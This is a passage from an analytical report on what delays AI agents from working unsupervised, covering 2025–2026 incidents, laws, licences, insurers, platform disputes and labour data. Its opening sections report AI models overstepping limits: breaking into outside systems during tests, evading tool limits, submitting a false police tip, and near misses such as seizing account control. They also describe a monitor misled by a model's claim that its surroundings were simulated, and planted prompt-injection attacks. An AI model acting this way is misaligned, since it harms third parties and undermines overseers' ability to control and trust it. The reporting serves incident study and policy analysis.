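In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on how the tests were set up, since the models had been told that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. It revised this explanation on 9 September, after researchers had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence, and concluded that the models had tended to read evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had recklessly pursued the task. In the most worrying case, clearer signs that the outside systems were real made little difference to what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about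 30% of the time.

The explanation for an incident matters because it determines which permissions people withdraw. If the test was badly configured, they have reason to fix it, but if the model disregarded signs of danger, they have reason to give every copy of it less freedom, including the copies that customers use. After the Metro collision, an independent federal agency decided what had failed. In 2026, the company that made the model reached both conclusions itself, though it also hired METR to investigate.

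### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

The behaviour disclosed in October is closer to what a customer's agent does every day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and evading limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

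On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, submitted one of the forms to a police website in Philadelphia, stating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police were angry at having waited months.

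It is hard to tell how common such behaviour is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such actions. Anthropic says the monitoring blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

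The table compares the responses.

| Incident | How it came to light | Permission withdrawn, and by whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | The user noticed | Replit separated development from live data | No end date |
| Claude models enter outside systems, 2026 | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests and some training | Under six weeks for the tests, longer for some training |
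| Claude Mythos 5 exceeds the limits of a British test, 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute reported it | The institute stopped giving models internet access as standard | No end date |
| Claude acts on ordinary websites, 2026 | Anthropic widened its search | Anthropic cut live internet access for internal evaluations | Until it can confirm that its monitoring works |

In each case, the organisation running or supplying the agent withdrew the permission. The British institute is a government body, but it changed only its own tests. Fortune reports calls for more regulation after the false tip but does not mention any order or penalty.

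These organisations responded by limiting what the agent could access and adding automated checks. None of them required a person to approve every step, the equivalent of the Metro's return to manual driving. Access limits and automated checks can delay some uses, but they also make it easier to justify letting an agent work unsupervised within the new limits.

### Less access in tests, fewer approvals in products

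In October, Anthropic seems to have become more cautious in its evaluations but less cautious in its products. It announced on 9 October that it had cut internet access in its evaluations, and on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans. By November, auto mode was the starting mode on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026).

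Internet access determines what an agent can reach, while auto mode determines who checks its actions. A company can let an agent work without approval on an offline computer, or require approval for every action of an agent that can reach the whole internet.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests also differ from ordinary use of its products. The company runs the tests without its usual product safeguards to measure what the model can do. It repeats them thousands of times, with no customer waiting for the result who might notice something odd. Anthropic later ran its product safeguards on the three main break-ins and found that those shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, while auto mode's check would have blocked two. Users of the products also had little vigilance to lose, since they were already approving 97% of prompts.

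This defence is less convincing for the October cases, because the model that sent the false tip was on sale and filling in a web form is an ordinary task for an agent. Auto mode is supposed to block harmful actions aimed outside the user's own systems, so it might have stopped the tip. But it missed one break-in in three in a retrospective test, so it will probably miss some false forms too.

Incentives may explain part of the contrast. Anthropic clearly takes the blame when an agent misbehaves in its own test, and a pause would set back only some research. If a customer's agent sends the same false tip, the customer shares the blame, and a pause would remove a feature that customers want. The harm to the police is the same in both cases, but Anthropic's share of the loss in the review inequality is larger in its own tests, so it has more reason to be careful there.

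### Too scattered and too quiet?

Railway and aviation accidents have changed what is permitted in those industries, but accidents involving AI agents may be too scattered and attract too little attention to have the same effect. The deaths in a train collision happen in one place on one day, while agents' mistakes are spread over thousands of separate user accounts.

The 2026 incidents support the point about quietness. The two hacked organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and the police had a false tip in their records for almost 12 weeks. Even Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which the company found only in August while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

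The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and routine checks easily miss events this rare. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random sample of 1% would have had a 94% chance of missing all six.

Automated monitoring can also fail when a model's written reasoning misdescribes its situation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 break-in because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. The monitors therefore classified its actions as harmless. An investigator who relied on the same record could make the same mistake, as Anthropic partly did in July.

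But news of an incident can travel quickly between AI companies. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records within two days and stop its tests on the same day. The search found other incidents that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Airlines respond similarly when a crash reveals a fault in an aircraft they also fly.

The effect of accidents on customers is much harder to find. In VentureBeat's survey, companies' willingness to let agents make unreviewed changes fell sharply between July and August, when the first disclosures appeared, but the cause is unknown. Over the same months, Anthropic gave its customers' agents more freedom by default. So far, accidents have interrupted the testing of agents but have not clearly delayed their use.

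People may have stayed calm because nobody died in any of these incidents and the damage was small compared with a train crash, rather than because the incidents were quiet. An agent that caused deaths through a hospital's drug orders would provoke a much stronger reaction once somebody traced the deaths to it. That could take months, during which the hospital might give the agent more freedom.

### A failure that hits every user at once

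Accidents with AI agents could happen to many users at once. Millions of people use copies of the same model, often with the same default settings and the same automated check, so one fault could affect all of them.

Suppose a million people use an agent, and on any day each has a one in 10,000 chance of losing important files. The average loss is the same whether the failures are independent or all have a single cause, but only failures with a single cause would look like a disaster. If the failures are independent, about 100 people lose files every day and hardly anyone else hears of it. If a single cause affects everyone at once, nothing happens for an average of 27 years, and then a million people lose their files on the same day.

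Anthropic's break-ins involved four different models but had a common cause. One outside company had built all the tests, and the same kind of misconfiguration left each test connected to the internet. A fault in a widely used tool could likewise affect agents from several AI companies.

An attacker could also make many agents fail at once, for example by planting instructions on a popular website that hijack any agent reading it. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 720 such attacks for Anthropic. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in a comparable mode. However, the testers had refined the attacks against an older Claude model. An attack designed for the current model might do better, and if it worked on one copy, it would probably work on many.

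Faults shared by many earlier machines had very different consequences. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. Regulators grounded the model worldwide, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and stopped flights and hospital appointments. Most customers kept the product, and CrowdStrike started releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

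The reaction to an agent failure would probably depend on whether it killed people and whether a gatekeeper had the power to stop the agent. Even without a gatekeeper, the AI company could restore manual approval for everyone with an update, and customers would then need people to give that approval. A firm that had dismissed the staff who used to check the work could be like a 1970s office building without elevator operators, and might have to choose between using an agent it no longer trusted and doing without the work.

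An accident would most plausibly lengthen the delay for agents if a model that many companies use failed on a large scale. Such a failure could slow adoption more abruptly than any railway accident did, because it would affect every industry that used the model. But it would cause less delay the more companies already depended on agents. Nobody has enough data to estimate how likely one is.

### Who has to report, and who investigates

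Aviation learned from accidents partly because people had to report them and the investigators were independent. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and publish its findings without an airline's consent. Since 1976, NASA has also run a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots who report a mistake promptly can often avoid a penalty, so investigators hear about dangers before anyone is hurt.

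Reporting duties for AI are newer and narrower. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers of such models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline.

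These duties would miss many of the incidents that show how agents behave. California's definition mainly covers events that injure or kill someone, or that indicate a heightened risk of catastrophe. A false police tip that lands in a spam folder would not meet either criterion. The laws also mostly require developers to report, so a business whose own agent sends wrong invoices for six months may have no one to report the errors to except its customers.

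AI agents have no established equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board. The closest is METR's investigation of the four break-ins. METR's agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, gives it wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, and METR could not have forced an unwilling company to provide it.

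Near misses become public only if a company chooses to publish them. Anthropic has described three in which auto mode stopped Claude inside the company. In the first, the billing request, Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the account. In the second, Claude tried to put an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. In the third, it was about to shut down processes and delete resources that hundreds of AI chips were using for training. All three would be useful to other companies whose agents have similar access.

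Currently, a company that searches hard for incidents and publishes them gets bad headlines, while one that doesn't search can truthfully report that it knows of none. Pilots began to report near misses commonly after the authorities offered them protection from penalties. Without similar protection, or a duty to search as well as to report, a low number of published agent accidents is weak evidence that agents are safe enough to work unsupervised.

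## Laws, licences and contracts that decide who may let an agent act

No regulator withdrew an agent's permission to act after the incidents of 2025 and 2026, partly because no regulator had granted it. An aviation authority must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, but a company can put an agent to work on its email without anyone's approval. Most office work therefore has no single authority that certifies agents, though some licensed work, such as prescribing drugs, does. Even in ordinary offices, several kinds of organisation can stop an agent from acting.

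### Who can refuse

| Who can refuse | What one refusal stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Every use the law covers, within its territory | Use elsewhere |
| Sector regulator | A regulated product or service, usually nationwide | Uses outside the regulator's remit |
| Licensing board | Selling a professional service in one state or country | Assisting a licensed person, and often work people do for themselves |
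| Platform owner | Agents on its own site | Rival sites |
| Insurer | Nothing directly, but the owner loses cover | Using the agent uninsured or finding another insurer |
| Employer | Approved use by its own staff | Use at other firms, and use the employer doesn't know about |
| Developer | Use of its own model | Other developers' models |

Only legislatures and some regulators can stop a use throughout a country. The effect of other gatekeepers depends on whether an agent needs consent from all of them or just one. A prescribing agent may need its developer, a state, a pharmacy and an insurer to agree, while an agent shopping for headphones can use any shop that allows it. If four gatekeepers decide independently and each has a 70% chance of agreeing by a certain date, an agent that needs all four has a 24% chance of getting permission by then, while an agent that needs any one of them has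 a 99% chance. The gap is smaller in practice because gatekeepers tend to copy each other.

### Contracts that nobody reads first

American law has let software make contracts unattended for more than 25 years. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that 49 states have adopted, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. A federal law from 2000 also recognises such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

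The drafters were thinking of ordering systems that followed fixed instructions. An AI agent can agree to terms its owner never imagined, and courts have decided few cases on when the owner can escape them. In a 2020 case, *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's highest court considered trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price after a technical fault. The exchange had reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what that side's programmer knew when writing the software. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the instruction that produced the deal.

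Companies can't easily blame the software either. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Contract law therefore allows unattended agents by default but tends to leave their owners to bear any losses. In the review inequality, this raises b, the share of a loss that falls on whoever decides whether to check the agent's work.

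### Europe's human-oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that select job applicants, mark exams, score credit or assess claims for public benefits, and some safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. The developer must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its results and stop it. The organisation that uses it must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority.

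The oversight required by the Act depends on the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, so it may be enough for a trained person to monitor a recruitment agent and overrule it when necessary, without approving every action. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For most of the other listed uses, developers assess their own compliance without certification by an outside body, and the authorities can step in later.

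An ordinary office agent is usually not high-risk, but its user can make it high-risk by giving it certain tasks. An employer that tells a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants may take on the developer's legal duties in addition to its own.

The duties for the listed uses were due to begin in August 2026, and those for products a year later. An amendment in force since 27 July moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the older General Data Protection Regulation applies to some of the same uses. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan, with exceptions that include explicit consent. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that even a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender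 relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee pass on the computer's answer.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is the closest match to past certifying bodies. State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). But Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. It did so for Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written.

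A patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. Doctronic's chatbot checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines and whether the drug is working. It can then send a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal to a pharmacy, or refer the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs, and Doctronic left injections off the list of about 190 permitted medicines.

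The legal basis is a promise by Utah's licensing division not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice or discipline the doctors whose names appear on the renewals. The promise is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement expressly does not endorse the product, and patients kept their right to sue. Either the office or Doctronic could end it at any time, for any reason. It ran for 12 months, so it expired in late October 2026 unless the state extended it.

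Utah agreed to let Doctronic's AI prescribe alone, with its autonomy increasing over three phases. Doctors would first review every decision, for the first 250 patients according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). They would then check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the trial was still in its first phase after seven months, with a doctor authorising every renewal.

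Doctronic's own doctors supplied the results for the first five months. The sample was small, but the results work out to 720 renewals recommended and 280 declined by the chatbot per 1,000 requests. The first doctor accepted about 655 of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and disagreed with the first in most cases, leaving about 22 that neither accepted. Doctors also thought the chatbot had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280 cases it declined.

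Counting a renewal as correct if either doctor accepted it gives a success rate of 97%. This is probably too generous, because a second doctor checked only the renewals that the first had questioned, and would presumably have objected to some of the 655 that the first accepted. Still, the doctors questioned 9% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving everything. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reviewers agreed with the chatbot as often as they agreed with each other. That is promising, but showing that the chatbot has reached its feasibility date would require comparing its performance on renewals with that of ordinary clinics.

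The safety data are also encouraging but limited. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

The medical licensing board could not veto the trial. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made and called for an immediate suspension. Its chairman, a family doctor, told Perrone that renewing a prescription can be dangerous when a patient's condition has changed, for example if someone taking a blood thinner develops a stomach ulcer. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had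 reviewed the plan before launch. The state continued the trial on the grounds that doctors were still checking each renewal, but later removed a drug from the list and set up a joint working group with the board.

Utah has about 1% of the American population, so its decision did not open the national market. Doctronic has spoken to regulators in Arizona, and Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes for waiving rules. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services outright. The law firm Hooper Lundy thinks other states may see similar disputes between agencies.

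The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could still assert authority over all of them. It told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot. It has signalled a hands-off approach under the current administration, but a new administration could be stricter. Sedasys, the sedation machine, needed FDA approval before any hospital could buy it, whereas Doctronic needed only one willing state and launched less than three months after the signatures.

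Utah is considering a more permanent system modelled on the licensing of doctors. The FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would supervise it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would police it afterwards. This would give medical agents something close to the certifying authority that aircraft have. The state has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals for trials.

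### Legal advice

Most American states similarly let only licensed lawyers represent other people in legal matters. People may represent themselves, though, and can have an AI agent draft the papers. In federal court, a lawyer or the person bringing the case must sign every filing and take responsibility for it. In January 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have AI coach a defendant through a traffic hearing after its founder reported threats from state bar officials.

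English regulators have been more accommodating. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. Clients must approve each step the system takes, and named solicitors remain accountable for its work. The regulator authorised the firm, as it would any other, so it did not have to decide whether software can be a lawyer.

### Amazon's case against shopping agents

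Platform owners can refuse agents access without new legislation. Amazon has tried to block Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account, through the courts and with technical barriers. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop using agents on Amazon and to destroy the data they had collected there, according to Jones Day (2026). An appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August.

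The appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's Comet runs on the shopper's own machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the shopper is the one accessing Amazon.

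This was a narrow victory for agents. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) quotes the judges as saying that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still restrict its users through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for those users. If the shopper is the one accessing the site, Amazon might be able to sue the shopper.

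The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

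The August decision may not protect Muse as well as it protects Comet. Muse runs on Meta's servers, so a court could find that Meta itself is accessing Amazon's computers. Where an agent's software runs could therefore decide whether a platform can use anti-hacking law to block it.

Amazon's stated reasons are partly about safety. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. But Amazon also has a commercial interest. Perplexity argues that the lawsuit is meant to suppress a competitor that undermines Amazon's advertising, and *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. The traders who kept electronic trading out of London's futures exchange had a similar interest in refusing, so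 neither refusal shows that the technology wasn't ready.

### Insurers and the cost of mistakes

Some insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

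An insurance exclusion for AI can make human review worth paying for, even though it prohibits nothing. A company whose insurer pays three quarters of its losses bears only a quarter itself, like the decider in the earlier example, who did better without review. If the insurer stops covering AI, the company bears the whole loss, and review becomes worth keeping. This ignores any effect of claims on premiums, which would give even an insured company some reason to be careful.

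An insurer's refusal to cover an agent would matter more where the law or a client requires insurance, as some states require of doctors. Even there, it would stop the agent only if every insurer refused, and some are willing to sell cover. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. It is uncertain how much the policy would have to pay. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, although the state has since asked for clearer terms. Courts have not decided whether the company behind a medical AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mainly because no one has brought a case on the question.

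### Developers that hold models back

A developer can keep a model from everyone outside the company, in every country and occupation at once. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, a November 2026 Axios report, suggests that this power may soon matter. Many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

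The companies' responses commit them to little. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. Even if either company withheld a model, people could still use its rivals' models and any model they had already downloaded.

Whether withholding a model creates an automation lag depends on why it is withheld. A model that its own developer can't control has not met the feasibility standard for most jobs, however capable it is, so the wait is mostly a capability delay. But if a developer withholds a model because it could help someone design a weapon, a company that could safely use it for bookkeeping faces a true permission delay, caused by a danger unrelated to bookkeeping. Older machines, such as elevators, rarely had this problem because they seldom had dangerous abilities unrelated to their jobs.

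The developer's own staff may not have to wait. According to Axios, employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would not make a model safe, as Anthropic points out, but it would make AI companies the first, and perhaps for a time the only, places where the most capable agents work.

### Certificates for autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a government agency, non-profit or company certify agents. This certifier would issue an "autonomy certificate" that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and setting. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes.

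Such a certificate would mainly show other developers and agents how much human involvement to expect. It wouldn't establish that an agent is safe or good at its job, because an agent certified as always asking for approval could still propose terrible ideas.

An agent's certificate could expire quickly, because a new tool or a different setting can change how the agent behaves. The developer would then have to renew the certificate, although minor changes could go through a faster process. If a developer updated its agent every two months and a full review took four months, the certified version would always be out of date. Aviation authorities, by contrast, can spend years certifying an aircraft because airlines will fly it for decades.

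The certification proposal would do little to change which agents are allowed to act unless someone made certificates compulsory. Amazon could admit only certified agents, for example, or insurers could cover only those. No single body approves agents now, but the certifier would then take on that role, and a backlog there could delay every agent waiting for approval.

### When a new rule starts the delay

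In the historical cases, a law or contract required employers to keep a person in the job, so changing that rule could end the lag. American railways, for example, could not drop most of their firemen until an arbitration board allowed it. Most uses of agents face no such requirement, so outside the licensed professions a new law is more likely to cause a lag than to end one.

American states have already passed some laws of this kind. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny treatment as medically unnecessary, and a licensed health professional must make that decision. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. These rules concern particular decisions, and none would prevent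 an agent from working unattended on a company's accounts.

Such laws can last much longer than the reasons for them. In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld Arkansas laws from 1907 and 1913 that still set minimum crews for many trains, long after the railways had given up steam. If agents improve as fast as recent tests suggest, a requirement that is sensible when passed could be out of date within a few years. An expiry date, like the one in Utah's agreement, would force lawmakers to reconsider it.

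Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

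More legislation would not necessarily delay agents further. Candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, but only the concern about jobs leads naturally to a law that keeps a person in the process. An age limit for chatbots, for example, would not affect whether an accountant may leave an agent running overnight. Congress could also shorten some delays by overriding stricter state laws.

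A general requirement for people to approve agents' actions seems unlikely, because it would take away a freedom that many users already have. When regulators required two pilots or two train drivers, they mostly preserved existing practice. A law against auto-approve would immediately interrupt work in thousands of companies, which would lobby against it. Narrower rules on hiring, medical care or insurance face less resistance, because fewer companies have handed those decisions to agents. A disaster could make a general requirement more likely, as the Los Angeles rail crash did for automatic braking.

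### Where to expect the old pattern

Delays for agents should come closest to the historical pattern in prescribing drugs, representing clients in court and flying passengers, since each needs a licence or certificate and a mistake can do serious harm. Agents may not be allowed to do this work until years after they are good enough. The delay will probably vary by state, because a company refused in one state can apply in another, which the makers of Sedasys could not do.

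In Europe, the delay for decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, depends on what regulators accept as effective oversight. If one trained employee can supervise an agent that handles thousands of applications, the law will add some cost but little delay. If regulators expect someone to examine each application properly, much of the old job will remain.

Whether an agent may shop or book depends on agreements between companies, so permission could change overnight. Amazon blocked Muse in an evening and could readmit it as quickly if the two companies agreed on terms.

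Programming, research and most internal office work have no outside gatekeeper like those in the historical cases, so the law gives little reason to expect a long delay there. Any delay has to come from the agents' own shortcomings, the cost of reorganising or the caution of the people using them. Many jobs combine tasks that need outside permission with tasks that don't. A clinic's agent can reschedule appointments without asking any authority, but it can't renew a patient's blood-pressure prescription on its own unless the state allows it.

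## Labour and industry data on attrition and competition

Even when no outside authority can block an AI agent, office workers who do the work by hand may oppose it, and managers who face no pressure may delay adopting it. Attrition could reduce the opposition as those workers leave, and a competitor could put pressure on the managers.

### How turnover sets the pace

Attrition ends an automation lag by reducing the number of workers with a stake in the old job. The employer stops hiring but promises not to dismiss anyone. Opposition fades as workers retire or move on, which is what happened with railway firemen.

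The speed depends on turnover, the share of workers who leave each year. If a share q leaves every year and the employer replaces none of them, the number of years until half remain is

t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − q)

| Yearly turnover | Years until half remain | Years until a tenth remain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| 14% | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 44.9 |

The two higher rates are close to real turnover rates. FACTA's *全国3位のコールセンター集積地／札幌は「AI雇用消滅」の近未来予想* (2026), a Japanese magazine article about call centres in Sapporo, puts the centres' yearly turnover at more than 30%, compared with about 14% across all industries. The 5% rate represents a job that people keep for most of their careers.

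The formula is optimistic because it assumes everyone is equally likely to leave. A former call-centre manager told FACTA that some recruits quit after their first day because they couldn't bear the customers' abuse. Once hiring stops, there are no new recruits to quit. Suppose 40 of 100 workers are new and leave at 60% a year, while the other 60 are settled and leave at 10%. Overall turnover starts at 30%, but after five years 36 people remain, compared with 17 if everyone had left at 30% a year.

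Attrition is therefore quickest in jobs that people don't want to keep, where workers usually have little power to block automation. Attrition takes decades in secure, well-organised professions, where opposition could last longest.

### Call centres

Call centres have high turnover and work that AI agents can plausibly do, so attrition should show up there early. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

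The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. This suggests a cause specific to call centres.

But a fall of 5.3% in two and a half years is much smaller than attrition alone could have produced. If annual turnover everywhere were 30%, as in Japan, a complete hiring freeze would have removed nearly 60% of the workforce over that period. At that turnover, a loss of about 2% a year means that employers replaced roughly 93% of the people who left. The Japanese rate may not hold worldwide, but even at half that rate, employers would have replaced about 86%.

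Philippine contact centres and related business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to industry figures cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by the economist JC Punongbayan. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan points out that the old target required growth of about 9.6% a year, while the new one requires roughly 4%, close to the 3.7% achieved in 2025. The cut may therefore reflect an unrealistic original target rather than damage from AI.

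Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine total covers one country and includes work other than answering calls. Companies may also be moving calls from rich countries to Manila, which shifts jobs between countries without automating them. AI could help them do so. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when software helps people work across languages.

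Revelio's sample may also contribute to the difference. Revelio compiles its data from public online CVs (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*), so it can miss workers who never post one.

Even a clear fall in call-centre headcount would not establish that attrition was ending a lag. If AI agents were already answering calls alone, the end of the lag would have caused the fall. The forum post *Where will call center workers go* argues that call centres have not automated further because "the tech isn't there yet". It says that people cost $2 to $10 a call, against pennies for an AI agent, and that several well-known companies dismissed their call-centre staff and soon rehired them. If the post is right, most of the remaining delay comes from limits in the technology. The rehiring also shows that high turnover makes a mistake easier to reverse, because a company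 that recruits constantly knows how to find and train new staff.

### What American job figures can distinguish

Across the American economy, industries more exposed to AI have not lost noticeably more jobs. Esposito and Zhang followed workplaces that were already open when ChatGPT appeared. By the first quarter of 2026, employment at these workplaces had fallen by 13.6% of its 2019 level, no faster than in the preceding years, and new workplaces had added more jobs than these lost. The fall was an estimated 1.1 percentage points larger in industries one standard deviation more exposed to language models than average, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

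This result could mean that AI has had no effect on payrolls, or that its effect is arriving too slowly to see. In Esposito and Zhang's model of the economy, a large efficiency gain that arrives all at once cuts paid hours by 4.6% almost immediately, which would have been obvious in the statistics. When the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23%, too little for payroll data to distinguish from no change, and then recover as existing businesses expand and new products appear.

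The two readings differ in what they predict for young workers. If AI is having a slow effect, it should appear first in the hiring of newcomers to exposed occupations, because employers can leave vacancies unfilled without dismissing anyone. There is some evidence of this. The Straits Times cites an August study from Stanford in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations lagged behind their peers' elsewhere, mostly because of weaker hiring. Esposito and Zhang cite a Revelio tracker that shows a gap of 20% for the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations and 7% for workers of all ages. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects on the American labour market may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

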